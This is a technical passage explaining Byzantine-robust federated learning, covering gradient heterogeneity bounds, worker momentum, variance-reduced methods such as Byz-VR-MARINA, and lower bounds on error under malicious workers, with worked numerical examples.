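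If worker 2's target changes from 6 to 1, its gradient becomes 4x − 2, which is zero at x = 0.5, while worker 1's is still zero at x = 3. The average loss is lowest at x = 1, where the two gradients are −2 and 2, so they cancel in the average without either being zero.

The table follows gradient descent from x = 11 with a step size of 0.2 and no attackers.

| Steps taken | Gradients with a shared minimum | Variance | Gradients without one | Variance |
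|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 32 | 144 | 8 and 42 | 289 |
| 1 | 4 and 16 | 36 | 3 and 22 | 90 |
| 2 | 2 and 8 | 9 | 0.5 and 12 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.25 and 1 | 0.14 | −1.69 and 3.25 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.008 and 0.031 | 0.0001 | −1.99 and 2.04 | 4.1 |

With two workers, the squared distance between the gradients is four times the variance. The honest spread ρ² therefore falls from 576 to almost zero in the first case but levels off at 16 in the second.

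Further training would not bring the second pair any closer, but adding a parameter would. With an intercept b, the model predicts x·input + b, and setting x = −2 and b = 5 fits both records exactly, so the workers share a minimum. A large neural network can also fit thousands of records exactly. Karimireddy and colleagues argued in 2022 that when such a model is trained, the honest workers' losses all fall together, so their gradients draw closer and attacks stand out more, especially towards the end of training.

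### The constants B² and G²

They expressed this as a condition on the variance between honest gradients. With L as the average of the honest workers' losses, the condition is that for every setting x,

average of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² over the honest workers ≤ B²‖∇L(x)‖²

At the minimum of L the right-hand side is zero, so every honest gradient must be zero there. In the first example, the variance is 2.25(x − 3)² and the squared average gradient is 6.25(x − 3)², so B² = 0.36.

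That ratio is the same at every step, so the distance between the two workers' gradients shrinks only in proportion to the average gradient. If B² is not too large for the number of attackers, an adaptive rule can still benefit, because its error shrinks along with the gradient it is estimating.

The general form adds a constant for the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero:

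average of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(x)‖²

The bound ζ² from the first section is the special case with B² = 0. Allouah and colleagues show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no such fixed bound exists even for very simple regressions. In their example, one worker's gradient is x and the other's is always 0, so the variance x²/4 grows without limit as x moves away from 0. But the squared average gradient is also x²/4, so the general form holds with B² = 1 and G² = 0.

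In the example without a shared minimum, G² must be at least 4, because the variance is 4 at x = 1, where the average gradient is zero. At a distance d from that point, the variance is (1.5d + 2)², which is at most 4.5d² + 8, and the squared average gradient is 6.25d². The condition therefore holds with G² = 8 and B² = 0.72. It also holds with G² = 4.4 and B² = 3.96, so more than one pair of constants can fit the same problem.

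### Bounds for convex losses

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues derive a valid pair from the shape of the losses. Let x* be the minimum of L, and let ℓ be the largest smoothness constant among the honest workers' losses, which limits how fast their gradients can change. Let μ be a positive number such that ‖∇L(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(x) − L(x*)) everywhere, so that a high average loss always comes with a steep slope. Then

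G² = 2 · (average of ‖∇Lᵢ(x*)‖² over the honest workers)

B² = 2ℓ/μ − 1

The proof starts by writing the variance as the average squared length of the gradients minus the squared length of their average. Each gradient is the sum of its value at x* and its change from x*, so its squared length is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths of these two parts. G² comes from the values at x*.

Convexity bounds the squared change in each honest gradient between x* and x by 2ℓ times the height of Lᵢ(x) above its tangent at x*. When we average these bounds, the tangents' slopes cancel because the honest gradients at x* add up to zero. This leaves 2ℓ(L(x) − L(x*)), which is at most (ℓ/μ)‖∇L(x)‖². Doubling this and subtracting ‖∇L(x)‖² gives (2ℓ/μ − 1)‖∇L(x)‖², so B² = 2ℓ/μ − 1.

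In both examples ℓ = 4 and μ = 2.5, so the formula gives B² = 2.2, well above the 0.36 and 0.72 found directly. It gives G² = 0 in the first example and G² = 8 in the second. The formula's G² is never more than twice the smallest valid value, because any valid G² must be at least the variance at x*. If the honest workers share a minimum, the doubling in the proof is unnecessary and B² = ℓ/μ − 1 suffices, which is 0.6 for these values of ℓ and μ.

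When μ is small, the bound on B² becomes very large, and sometimes B² really is large. In the model with an intercept, worker 1's gradient is its prediction error times the vector (1, 1), and worker 2's is its error times (2, 1). These directions are only 18 degrees apart. If the two errors have opposite signs, the gradients can nearly cancel in the average while each of them remains long. If θ is the angle between the directions, the worst case gives

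B² = (1 + cos θ)/(1 − cos θ)

which is about 38. Adding a term for the squared input to the model widens the angle and lowers B² to 16, and a further term for the cubed input lowers it to 10. A model with just enough parameters can therefore have a shared minimum and still have a large B². More parameters help in this example because they make the two records look less alike to the model, though not every added parameter would do so.

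Neural network losses are not convex, so these bounds do not cover them. The condition with G² = 0 also requires more than a shared minimum, because every honest gradient must be zero wherever the average gradient is zero, including at other points that training can reach, such as poor local minima. Karimireddy and colleagues state that the condition holds for sufficiently large models and typically in realistic settings, but the convex theory does not prove this.

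### What happened when the network was wider

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Twenty workers, three of them attackers, trained a network for 3,000 rounds without momentum, and the honest workers held different digits. The base aggregation rule was the geometric median. They varied the network's size by multiplying its layer widths by a scale factor.

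Wider networks reached a lower training loss despite the attackers, and their measured B² was smaller. Both results agree with the theory, but the smaller B² is stronger evidence because larger networks usually fit their training data better even without attackers. MNIST is also easy to fit. Measurements of B² can cover only the parameter values reached during training, while the condition applies to all parameter values.

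### Averaging out the noise with worker momentum

Batch noise can remain even when workers share a minimum. Suppose a worker holds two records with input 1, one with target 2 and the other with target 4. At x = 3 its full gradient is zero, but the gradient from a batch of one record is either 1 or −1.

Worker momentum reduces this noise. Each honest worker i keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average to the server instead of the latest gradient. With gᵢ,ₜ as its gradient in round t and α = 1 − β,

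mᵢ,ₜ = α·gᵢ,ₜ + (1 − α)·mᵢ,ₜ₋₁

In the first round, each honest worker sends the gradient itself. The result is an average of roughly the last 1/α gradients, which is ten for β = 0.9.

Karimireddy and colleagues calculated the resulting spread in 2021 for workers whose data come from the same source. Let Dₜ be the expected squared distance between two honest workers' averages in round t. At first D₁ ≤ 2σ², since each gradient has noise of variance at most σ². In each later round, the old difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − α and the workers add fresh, independent noise, so

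Dₜ ≤ (1 − α)²·Dₜ₋₁ + 2α²σ²

Replacing (1 − α)² with the larger number 1 − α and applying the inequality repeatedly gives

Dₜ ≤ 2α²σ² · [1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(t−2)] + 2σ²(1 − α)^(t−1)

The sum in square brackets is at most 1/α, so the server can count on a spread of

ρ² = 2σ²(α + (1 − α)^(t−1))

For β = 0.9, the bound falls to 49% of the original 2σ² by round 10, 24% by round 20 and 11% by round 50, then levels off at 10%. Keeping the factor (1 − α)² would give a limit of 2σ²·α/(2 − α), or about 5% of the original, so the true spread ends up about half as large as the bound.

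Averaging over rounds does not remove heterogeneity. Suppose σ² = 1 and two workers' true gradients always differ by the same vector of length 1. Without momentum, the expected squared distance between the vectors they send is 3. With β = 0.99 it falls to about 1.01, and more averaging cannot bring it below 1.

A larger β also makes the average follow the current gradient more slowly, because more of the average comes from earlier settings of the model. In the 2021 convergence theorem, α is therefore proportional to the step size. Both shrink as the planned number of rounds grows, so the noise in the spread goes to zero in long runs, whereas a fixed β always leaves some noise.

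### Why the server cannot do without memory

A better aggregation rule cannot replace this averaging over time. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit for every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled each round's vectors among the workers. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are of this kind when workers send fresh gradients. So is centred clipping, because it reuses its last output but does not track which worker sent what. For some strongly convex problem, where the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, such a method keeps an expected excess loss of order

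δσ²/μ

however long training runs. The result requires enough workers for chance fluctuations to be small.

The proof uses the same kind of imitation as the second section's argument for the order δρ², but repeats it in every round. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, up to 60 of them attackers, with σ = 1 and μ = 1. In the first problem, everyone is honest. Each worker's gradient is x − 10 with probability 1% and x otherwise, so the average gradient is x − 0.1 and the best setting is x = 0.1. In the second problem, every honest worker always sends x, so the best setting is 0, but in each round about ten of the 60 attackers send x − 10 to imitate the rare gradient from the first problem.

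A method that ignores who sent which vector must give the same answer to both problems, so it misses at least one of the two minima. The same gradients do more harm when the loss is flatter, because the minima are farther apart. With μ = 0.01, they are 10 apart instead of 0.1.

The server could tell the two problems apart if it kept records of what each worker sent. After 100 rounds of the first problem, each of the 1,000 workers has sent the rare value about once. In the second problem, 940 workers have never sent it, and the 60 attackers have sent it about 17 times each. With worker momentum, the vectors already contain this history. The honest workers' averages lie close together, while an attacker that keeps pushing in one direction stands apart, so the server can still use a rule that considers only one round at a time.

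This works only if the attackers are the same workers throughout. If different workers could attack in each round, the limit would apply to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance so that attackers cannot pose as someone else.

### When honest gradients stay apart

Small models often have no shared minimum, as in the one-parameter example. Even a larger model does not help when labels conflict. For example, two hospitals with different diagnostic criteria might label identical scans differently. If both workers have input 1 but their targets are 3 and 1, no function of the input can fit both records. Their gradients in the one-parameter model are x − 3 and x − 1, which differ by 2 at every x, so training does not bring them closer.

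*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson et al., 2026) studies this situation for linear regression. Each honest worker's data follow a linear model with its own true parameters θᵢ, plus random errors in the labels. The inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance for every worker. The gradient of worker i's expected loss is then 2(x − θᵢ), so the difference between two workers' gradients depends only on their true parameters, not on x.

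In practice, workers compute gradients from a limited number of records, τ, which this analysis assumes are fresh in every round. Toso and colleagues find that, up to constants, G² is the average squared distance between the workers' true parameters plus a noise term of order 1/τ, and that B² is also of order 1/τ. Using ten times as many records therefore cuts B² and the noise term in G² to about a tenth, but even unlimited data would leave the differences between the true parameters. They obtain a similar result for nonlinear regression, where differences between the workers' true functions remain.

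The result that B² vanishes with more data depends on the assumption about the inputs. In the first example, the two workers have inputs of different sizes, and their B² is 0.36 even though their gradients contain no noise.

The fresh records also explain why noise can persist in a large model. A network trained repeatedly on the same records may eventually fit each one, including those with wrong labels, and then even a batch of one record has a gradient of zero. When the records are always new, the network cannot fit their errors in advance, so only larger batches or more averaging over time can bring the honest workers' vectors closer.

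### Giving each worker its own final layer

Workers whose labels conflict can still agree on part of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues split the network into shared layers, which turn an input into a list of useful features, and a final layer that each worker keeps for itself. In the example with input 1 and targets 3 and 1, let x be the shared parameter and let worker i predict hᵢ·x. When x = 1, the workers can fit their data by choosing h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and neither worker's gradient then changes x.

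In each round, an honest worker fits its final layer to one batch of data while the shared layers stay fixed. It then uses a second batch to compute a gradient for the shared layers, averages this with its earlier gradients through momentum, and sends the result to the server. The server applies a robust rule to the workers' vectors and updates the shared layers. The final layers never leave the workers, so attackers can influence them only through the shared layers.

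Toso and colleagues bound the variance between the honest gradients for the shared layers, averaged over all rounds. The bound contains the initial error of the shared layers divided by the number of rounds, noise terms that shrink with more records or a smaller step size, and the average squared length of the shared gradient. It has no constant term for differences between the workers' final layers, which would otherwise appear in G². With a suitable step size, every term in the bound shrinks as the number of rounds or records grows.

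The result depends on strong assumptions. One set of shared layers must allow every worker to fit its own data, apart from label noise. Training must start close to that solution and stay close to it, each worker must fit its final layer exactly in every round, and the aggregation rule's κ must be small enough.

The experiments compared this method with a single shared model, using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by either Krum or the trimmed mean. Each round had 50 honest workers and five attackers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each worker held only two classes. When the attackers copied an honest worker, the single model reached 46–47% accuracy on the workers' own test data, compared with about 88.5% with separate final layers. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, accuracy rose from 70–71% to about 92%. In a test on predicting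 exam scores at different schools, with 20 honest workers and five attackers, the method reduced squared error by 3.5–17.7%, depending on the attack and the aggregation rule.

Some of these gains come from an easier task rather than better resistance to attackers. A CIFAR-10 worker with its own final layer only has to tell apart two classes instead of ten, which would raise accuracy even without attackers. A further test on FEMNIST gives more direct evidence of resistance because it includes a comparison without attacks. With five attackers and only ten honest workers, separate final layers kept accuracy near 90%, close to the level without attacks, while the single model's accuracy fell far below that level.

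## What does an adaptive rule gain over a whole training run?

When the honest workers share a minimum, an adaptive rule lets training get as close to it as the remaining noise allows, whereas a rule with a constant error can leave the model some distance away. This gain comes late in training, because the honest gradients lie far apart early on and the adaptive rule may then have the larger error.

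### What one step achieves without noise

Suppose that every honest worker sends its true gradient. The server's rule returns ∇L(x) + e, where L is the average of the honest losses and e is the rule's error. Suppose also that ∇L changes by at most ℓ times the distance the model moves. A step from x to x′ then satisfies a standard inequality, in which the dot stands for the inner product:

L(x′) ≤ L(x) + ∇L(x)·(x′ − x) + (ℓ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

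With a step size of 1/ℓ, the model moves by −(∇L(x) + e)/ℓ. Inserting this makes the products of ∇L(x) and e cancel, which leaves

L(x′) ≤ L(x) − (‖∇L(x)‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2ℓ)

The step is therefore certain to lower the loss whenever the error is shorter than the gradient.

Now compare two kinds of error. If all we know is that ‖e‖² ≤ E² for some constant E, such as the δτ that attackers can gain against centred clipping with a fixed radius, we can add up the inequality over T steps. The total decrease cannot exceed F₀, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, so

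average of ‖∇L(x)‖² over T steps ≤ 2ℓF₀/T + E²

More steps shrink the first term but not E², which is an error floor.

For an adaptive rule, ‖e‖² is at most cδ times the average squared distance between honest gradients, which is twice their variance. If that variance is at most B²‖∇L(x)‖², then ‖e‖² ≤ 2cδB²‖∇L(x)‖², and each step gives

L(x′) ≤ L(x) − (1 − 2cδB²)·‖∇L(x)‖²/(2ℓ)

As long as 2cδB² is below 1, every step makes progress until the gradient is zero. Adding up the steps as before gives

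average of ‖∇L(x)‖² over T steps ≤ 2ℓF₀/((1 − 2cδB²)·T)

There is no floor. Attackers can slow training by a factor of 1/(1 − 2cδB²), but they can't stop it short of the minimum.

The condition can be written as κB² < 1, where κ = 2cδ is the robustness coefficient. A rule like the geometric median, whose κ hardly shrinks as attackers become rarer, can therefore also reach the minimum if B² is small enough. Adapting to the spread among honest workers removes the floor, and a smaller κ allows a larger B².

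Progress is even faster when a high loss always comes with a steep slope, that is, when ‖∇L(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(x) − L(x*)) as in the previous section. Each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most

1 − (μ/ℓ)(1 − κB²)

In the earlier example, suppose nine honest workers hold the record with gradient x − 3, nine hold the record with gradient 4(x − 3), and two more workers are attackers. For these gradients, B² = 0.36 and μ and ℓ are both 2.5. The trimmed mean's proven κ is 0.84, so κB² is about 0.30 and each step leaves at most about 30% of the excess loss. After ten steps, less than 0.001% remains.

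### A one-parameter example

Let the average loss be L(x) = x²/2, so the gradient is x and the minimum is at 0. Training starts at x = 1 with a step size of 0.5. One server uses an adaptive rule whose error is at most 0.5|x|, and another uses a rule whose error can reach 0.2 at any x. In both cases, the attackers push the rule's output as far as they can to keep the model away from 0.

Under the adaptive rule, the server receives 0.5x instead of x, so each step takes the model from x to 0.75x. Under the constant error, it receives x − 0.2, so each step takes the model to 0.5x + 0.1.

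| Steps taken | Distance, adaptive rule | Its largest error | Distance, constant error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.225 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.201 |
| 25 | 0.00075 | 0.0004 | 0.200 |

The adaptive rule's error limit drops below 0.2 only once |x| is below 0.4. Until then the constant error is smaller, so the second server moves ahead, and it is still slightly ahead after five steps. From the sixth step on, the adaptive rule leads, and its lead keeps growing because the second server's model has nearly stopped at 0.2.

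The adaptive rule's slow start matters little in a long run. If a server could switch from the constant-error rule to the adaptive one at 0.4, it would finish only about one step earlier than with the adaptive rule alone. In a run of three or four steps, though, the adaptive rule would be worse.

At x = 0.2 the attackers cancel the second server's gradient exactly, so its model stays there whatever the step size. A server can average away random noise by taking smaller steps, but it can't remove this error that way.

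### The two convergence theorems of 2022

Real workers compute gradients from small batches, so their vectors also contain noise. Karimireddy and colleagues proved two theorems for this case. The theorems apply to training that uses worker momentum and any rule that meets the agnostic definition, and they don't require the losses to be convex.

The first assumes bounded heterogeneity, meaning that the variance between the honest workers' true gradients never exceeds ζ². Up to a numerical constant, the average of E‖∇L(x)‖² over T rounds is then at most

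cδζ² + σ·√(ℓF₀·(cδ + 1/n)/T) + ℓF₀/T

The term ℓF₀/T comes from the starting point, as in the noise-free calculation. The square-root term comes from batch noise, whose variance within each worker is at most σ². It shrinks more slowly, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The term cδζ² comes from heterogeneity and does not depend on T, so longer training does not reduce it.

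Inside the square root, the 1/n term comes from averaging over n workers, and the cδ term comes from attackers hiding in the noise. Without attackers, only 1/n remains, and ten times as many workers need a tenth as many rounds to reduce the noise term to a given level. This matches ordinary distributed training, a speedup that earlier analyses for heterogeneous data did not achieve. With cδ = 0.1, however, going from 100 to 1,000 workers lowers 1/n + cδ from 0.11 to 0.101, so reaching that level takes only 8% fewer rounds.

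The conflicting labels from the previous section illustrate the floor. Nine honest workers have the gradient x − 3 and nine have x − 1, so the average is x − 2 and the variance is 1 at every x. Two attackers copy the workers that send x − 1. The trimmed mean then returns x − 2 + 0.125, and training ends at x = 1.875 instead of 2. The median returns x − 1, and training ends at x = 1.

The squared average gradient at these end points is 0.016 for the trimmed mean and 1 for the median. The theorem's explicit floor, 60cδζ², is about 25 for the trimmed mean with the constants proved so far. The formula shows how the floor depends on attackers and heterogeneity, but its value is far too large to predict where this run would end.

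The second theorem replaces the fixed limit ζ² with the condition that the variance is at most B²‖∇L(x)‖². If B² is below 1/(60cδ), the same average is, up to a constant, at most

1/(1 − 60cδB²) · [σ·√(ℓF₀·(cδ + 1/n)/T) + ℓF₀/T]

The bound no longer has a floor and is now the bound for workers with identical data, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on T. Attackers can therefore slow training on heterogeneous data, but the average squared gradient still goes to zero.

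Both theorems bound an average over all rounds, so they don't guarantee that the last model is the best one. They also concern the gradient rather than the loss, and when the loss is non-convex, the gradient can be zero at a poor local minimum.

### Why the rule must find the spread by itself

Karimireddy and colleagues call the agnostic rule "crucial to our overparameterized convergence result", the theorem without an error floor. They explain that the honest gradients draw closer together during training, and that only "an aggregator which automatically adapts the quality of its output" can take advantage of this.

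The proof makes the reason more precise. After one step with step size γ, the expected loss satisfies

E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) − (γ/2)‖∇L(x)‖² + γ·E‖m̄ − ∇L(x)‖² + γ·E‖m − m̄‖²

where m̄ is the average of the honest workers' momentum vectors and m is what the rule returns. The difference m̄ − ∇L(x) comes from batch noise and from the delay in momentum. The difference m − m̄ is the aggregation error, whose expected squared length is at most cδρ².

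With momentum, the bound on ρ² in a given round contains a weighted sum of B²E‖∇L(x)‖² over all earlier rounds. The server can't compute this sum because that requires the true average gradient, which it is trying to estimate. It therefore has no valid value to give a rule that takes ρ² as an input. An agnostic rule doesn't need one, and the proof can subtract the rule's error from the progress that the gradient term guarantees.

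Under bounded heterogeneity, by contrast, the bound on ρ² depends only on σ², ζ², the momentum weight and the round number. An operator who knew these could calculate this bound before training and give it to a non-agnostic rule. That rule could also meet an error bound of order cδζ², so here the agnostic property removes the need to know σ² and ζ² but does not lower the error floor.

The limit 1/(60cδ) on B² is thirty times stricter than the noise-free condition 2cδB² < 1. Much of the difference comes from the proof, which repeatedly bounds the squared length of a sum by a multiple of the summed squared lengths of its parts.

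### How Byz-VR-MARINA removes the noise

Momentum removes noise slowly, which is why both theorems contain a square-root term. Gorbunov and colleagues remove the noise faster in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, uses the fact that a worker with a finite set of records can measure a *change* in its gradient much more accurately than the gradient itself.

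At the start of each round, the server and all workers share a gradient estimate g and use it to move the model from x to x′. The server then draws a random number that decides what the honest workers send:

- With a small probability p, each honest worker i computes its full gradient ∇Lᵢ(x′) on all its records and sends it.
- Otherwise, worker i picks a small batch of records and computes the batch gradient at both x′ and x. It sends the difference, and the server adds the difference to g.

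The server applies an agnostic robust rule to the resulting vectors, and the output becomes the next g.

Suppose every honest worker holds both records from the previous section's example in which the records share no minimum. Their gradients are x − 3 and 4x − 2. The average loss is lowest at x = 1, where the gradients are −2 and 2. A worker that sends the gradient of one random record therefore has a noise variance of 4 at that point, no matter how long training has run.

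Workers can instead send the change in their gradients as the model moves. If the model moves by s, the first record's gradient changes by s and the second's by 4s. The average change is 2.5s, and each record's change differs from it by 1.5s, so the noise variance is 2.25s². For a move of 0.1 this is 0.0225, and for a move of 0.001 it is about 0.000002. The honest vectors get closer together as the steps get shorter, even though this small model can't fit both records.

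Gorbunov and colleagues prove more generally that the expected squared distance between honest vectors is at most a constant times the expected squared length of the last step, plus heterogeneity terms that are zero when the workers have identical data. A follow-up, *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, says the server's rule has to be agnostic to this variance because it changes during training.

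The gain appears in the inequality for one step. For a step size γ, not necessarily 1/ℓ, and an estimate with error e,

L(x′) ≤ L(x) − (γ/2)‖∇L(x)‖² − (1/(2γ) − ℓ/2)·‖x′ − x‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖²

At γ = 1/ℓ, the term with ‖x′ − x‖² vanishes and the inequality reduces to the earlier one. With a smaller γ, this term lowers the bound in proportion to the squared length of the step. When all workers have the same data, that squared length also limits the new error that noise and attackers add in a round. The reduction therefore outweighs the error when γ is small enough.

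The step size must also allow for errors that persist. In a difference round, the server builds on its previous estimate, so any error the attackers have added stays in the estimate until the next full-gradient round, on average 1/p rounds later.

The effect remains when workers compress their messages. For example, a worker might send a random tenth of the entries of a difference, each multiplied by ten so that the result is correct on average. This adds variance equal to nine times the squared length of the difference, which also goes to zero as the steps shorten. Compressing the gradients themselves would add noise in proportion to their size, which can stay large for an individual worker when the data is heterogeneous.

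### Its rate and its floor

Let x̂ be a setting picked at random from the T that training passed through. The main theorem for Byz-VR-MARINA states that

E‖∇L(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(γT) + 24cδζ²/p

where Φ₀ is the starting excess loss plus γ/p times the squared error of the first gradient estimate. With identical data ζ² is zero, so the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times for the noise term under momentum.

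If the loss also satisfies the slope condition with constant μ, the excess loss falls by a constant factor in every round, down to a floor of

24cδζ²/(pμ)

The theorem in the main text omits the p here, but the general version in the appendix and the proof both include it. The theorem requires γμ ≤ p/4, which limits the guaranteed speed. If p is 1%, the bound on the excess loss falls by at most 0.25% per round, so a tenfold reduction takes more than 900 rounds.

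With 1,000 records per worker and batches of ten, however, setting p = 10/1,000 means that workers compute a full gradient only about once in a hundred rounds. Over the whole run, the full gradients then take no more computation than the batches.

With the same p, 24/p is 2,400, so the stated floor looks large. *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023) reduces it with a small change to the method. In Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, each worker adds its difference to its own previous vector instead of to the server's estimate, which contains whatever attackers contributed in earlier rounds. The floor then falls to order cδζ², as in the first theorem of 2022.

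A closer look at the original proof suggests that the factor 1/p was never a property of the method. The proof averages over the two kinds of round before it splits the error into parts, and the split multiplies the heterogeneity term by about 3/p. But in a full-gradient round the honest average is exactly ∇L(x′), so no split is necessary and the squared error is at most 4cδζ². In a difference round, heterogeneity adds only terms proportional to the squared step length. An agnostic rule meets its bound in each kind of round separately, since it does not need to know which spread to expect. Treating the rounds separately in the proof gives

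E‖∇L(x̂)‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(γT) + 8cδζ²

with the same step size. For p = 1%, this floor is 300 times lower than the published one.

Version 2.0 still has a better guarantee on speed. Without compression, the attackers' contribution to the bound on the number of rounds is smaller by a factor of √(m/b), where m is the number of records per worker and b is the batch size. With 1,000 records per worker and batches of ten, that is a factor of ten. Rammal and colleagues also propose Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which has an even better bound and never requires workers to send an uncompressed gradient during training.

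### What variance reduction requires

As the previous section described, methods that ignore which worker sent what cannot reduce their excess loss below the order of δσ²/μ for some problems. Byz-VR-MARINA is such a method, yet it reaches the minimum when all workers have identical data. Gorbunov and colleagues explain that the two results don't conflict. The limit assumes noise that keeps its full variance σ² throughout training, whereas the noise in Byz-VR-MARINA's gradient differences goes to zero, so attackers can no longer "hide in the noise".

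This requires a finite dataset that each honest worker can occasionally go through in full. The noise must also come from the choice of records, so that it largely cancels between x and x′. If workers add fresh random noise to every message, for example to protect privacy, that noise does not cancel in the differences.

Some forms of variance reduction work poorly with robust rules. The earlier method Byrd-SAGA combined the geometric median with SAGA, which corrects each new gradient using stored gradients for individual records. The standard analysis of SAGA relies on unbiased estimates, which are right on average, but robust rules are generally biased. Byrd-SAGA's guarantee was therefore much worse than that of ordinary SAGA, even without attackers. The estimator in Byz-VR-MARINA is already biased in any given round, and its analysis does not need unbiased estimates.

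Gorbunov and colleagues tested the predicted speed by training logistic regression on a9a, a public dataset for yes-or-no prediction. Four honest workers and one attacker each had the full dataset, and the server used the coordinate-wise median after bucketing in groups of two. The excess loss fell by a roughly constant factor per pass through the data, both without an attack and under four attacks. Plain gradient descent with small batches and worker momentum did not achieve this.

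The advantage was less clear when the researchers divided the records among the honest workers and used five attackers. Variance reduction did best without an attack and against two attacks that stay close to the honest vectors. Momentum did best when attackers reversed their labels or the signs of their gradients.

### Losses that become steeper without limit

All the results so far assume that a constant ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes, but some losses have no such constant. For example, the gradient of L(x) = x⁴ is 4x³, which changes at a rate of 12x², so it changes faster the farther x is from 0. A step size that is safe near the minimum can then be far too large elsewhere.

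*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) replaces ℓ with a limit that grows with the gradient, roughly L₀ + L₁‖∇L(x)‖ for constants L₀ and L₁. Honest workers send momentum vectors, and the server combines them into one vector v with a robust rule. The model then moves a fixed distance γ in the direction −v, so the step cannot overshoot by more than γ, however long v is.

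The proof uses the same kind of adaptation, but with distances instead of squared distances. It requires the rule's error to be at most κ times the average distance of the honest vectors from their mean. The earlier section's inequality for the geometric median has this form, with κ = 2.25 for 20 workers and two attackers.

One step then satisfies

L(x′) ≤ L(x) − γ‖∇L(x)‖ + 2γ‖v − ∇L(x)‖ + a term of order γ²

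so progress is certain only while the error is less than half as long as the gradient, and γ is small enough. Over T rounds, the smallest expected gradient length is at most of order T^(−1/4), plus a floor of 4κζ. A gradient length of order T^(−1/4) corresponds to a squared length of order 1/√T, the same as for the noise term in the 2022 theorems.

When the honest workers have identical data, ζ is zero and the floor vanishes. Momentum then reduces the noise, and the rule's error shrinks with it. With heterogeneous data, the floor can be high. For the geometric median in the example above, it is 9ζ, nine times the typical disagreement between honest workers. The floor might disappear under the B² condition, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Without noise, the one-step inequality suggests that the floor would disappear if 2κB were below 1, because the error would then always be less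 than half as long as the gradient.

In a test on handwritten digits with 20 workers, three of them attackers, Bolatov and colleagues compared ordinary momentum steps with steps whose length shrank on a preset schedule, regardless of v. When attackers reversed the signs of their gradients, the steps of preset length reached 86% accuracy. Ordinary momentum steps reached about 82% with a decreasing step size and 77–79% with a constant one. The methods did about equally well under two other attacks. Every method used nearest-neighbour mixing and the same adaptive rules, so the difference measures the benefit of controlling the step length, not of adapting to the honest spread.

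## Under what conditions does the gain hold, and when is it lost?

An adaptive rule can bring training to the honest minimum only if every honest gradient is zero there and enough honest workers have data that reveal where it is. When honest gradients differ at the minimum, every algorithm has an error floor, and a well-chosen fixed threshold can do as well as an adaptive rule.

### Two worlds that no algorithm can tell apart

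Suppose 100 workers train a model with one parameter x. Ninety of them send the gradient x, and the other ten send x − 10/3. If all 100 are honest, the average gradient is x − 1/3, so the minimum is at 1/3. Their gradients have variance 1 at every x, so ζ² = 1. If the ten are instead attackers who invented their data, the honest workers' minimum is at 0.

The server receives the same messages in both worlds in every round. Records of who sent what can help it detect attackers that hide in batch noise, but they don't help here, because an honest worker with unusual data also sends an unusual gradient every round. Whatever the server outputs is at least 1/6 away from one of the two minima, and at a distance of 1/6 the squared average gradient is 1/36.

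Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2022 that for every algorithm there are smooth, strongly convex losses on which the expected squared gradient at the output is at least of order δζ² and the expected excess loss is at least of order δζ²/μ. Neither bound depends on how many gradients the workers compute.

Adapting to the spread among honest workers only determines which world the error occurs in. An agnostic rule set to withstand ten attackers must follow the 90 workers that agree, so training ends at 0 in both worlds. In the peaceful world, the squared gradient at 0 is 1/9, four times its value at the halfway point.

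### The breakdown point falls as B² grows

The order δζ² assumes a fixed limit on the variance between honest gradients. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues used the looser limit G² + B²‖∇L(x)‖² and found that B² lowers the attacker fraction that any algorithm can withstand. For strongly convex L and G² > 0, an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)f)

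The first inequality gives a breakdown point of one half for B² = 0, a quarter for B² = 2 and a tenth for B² = 8. When 10% of workers are attackers, the floor in the second inequality is G²/(8μ(8 − B²)). This floor is eight times as high at B² = 7 as at B² = 0, and it grows without limit as B² approaches 8.

The proof again uses two worlds, but with losses of different steepness:

| Number of workers | Loss of each | Gradient |
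|---|---|---|
| f | (a/2)‖x − z‖² | a(x − z) |
| n − 2f | ‖x‖²/(2K) | x/K |
| f | (a/2)‖x‖² | ax |

Either of the two small groups could be the attackers. If the workers pulling towards z are the attackers, the honest minimum is at 0. If they are honest, it lies between 0 and z, and it moves close to z when K is large. The large middle group is honest in both cases, but its losses are then almost flat and hardly affect where the minimum lies.

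G² limits how far apart the minima can be, and B² limits how much the steepness can differ between groups. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), K can grow without bound, and ‖z‖² can grow in proportion to K without violating either limit, so no finite guarantee is possible. Below this breakdown point, K has a maximum, and the same construction gives the lower bound.

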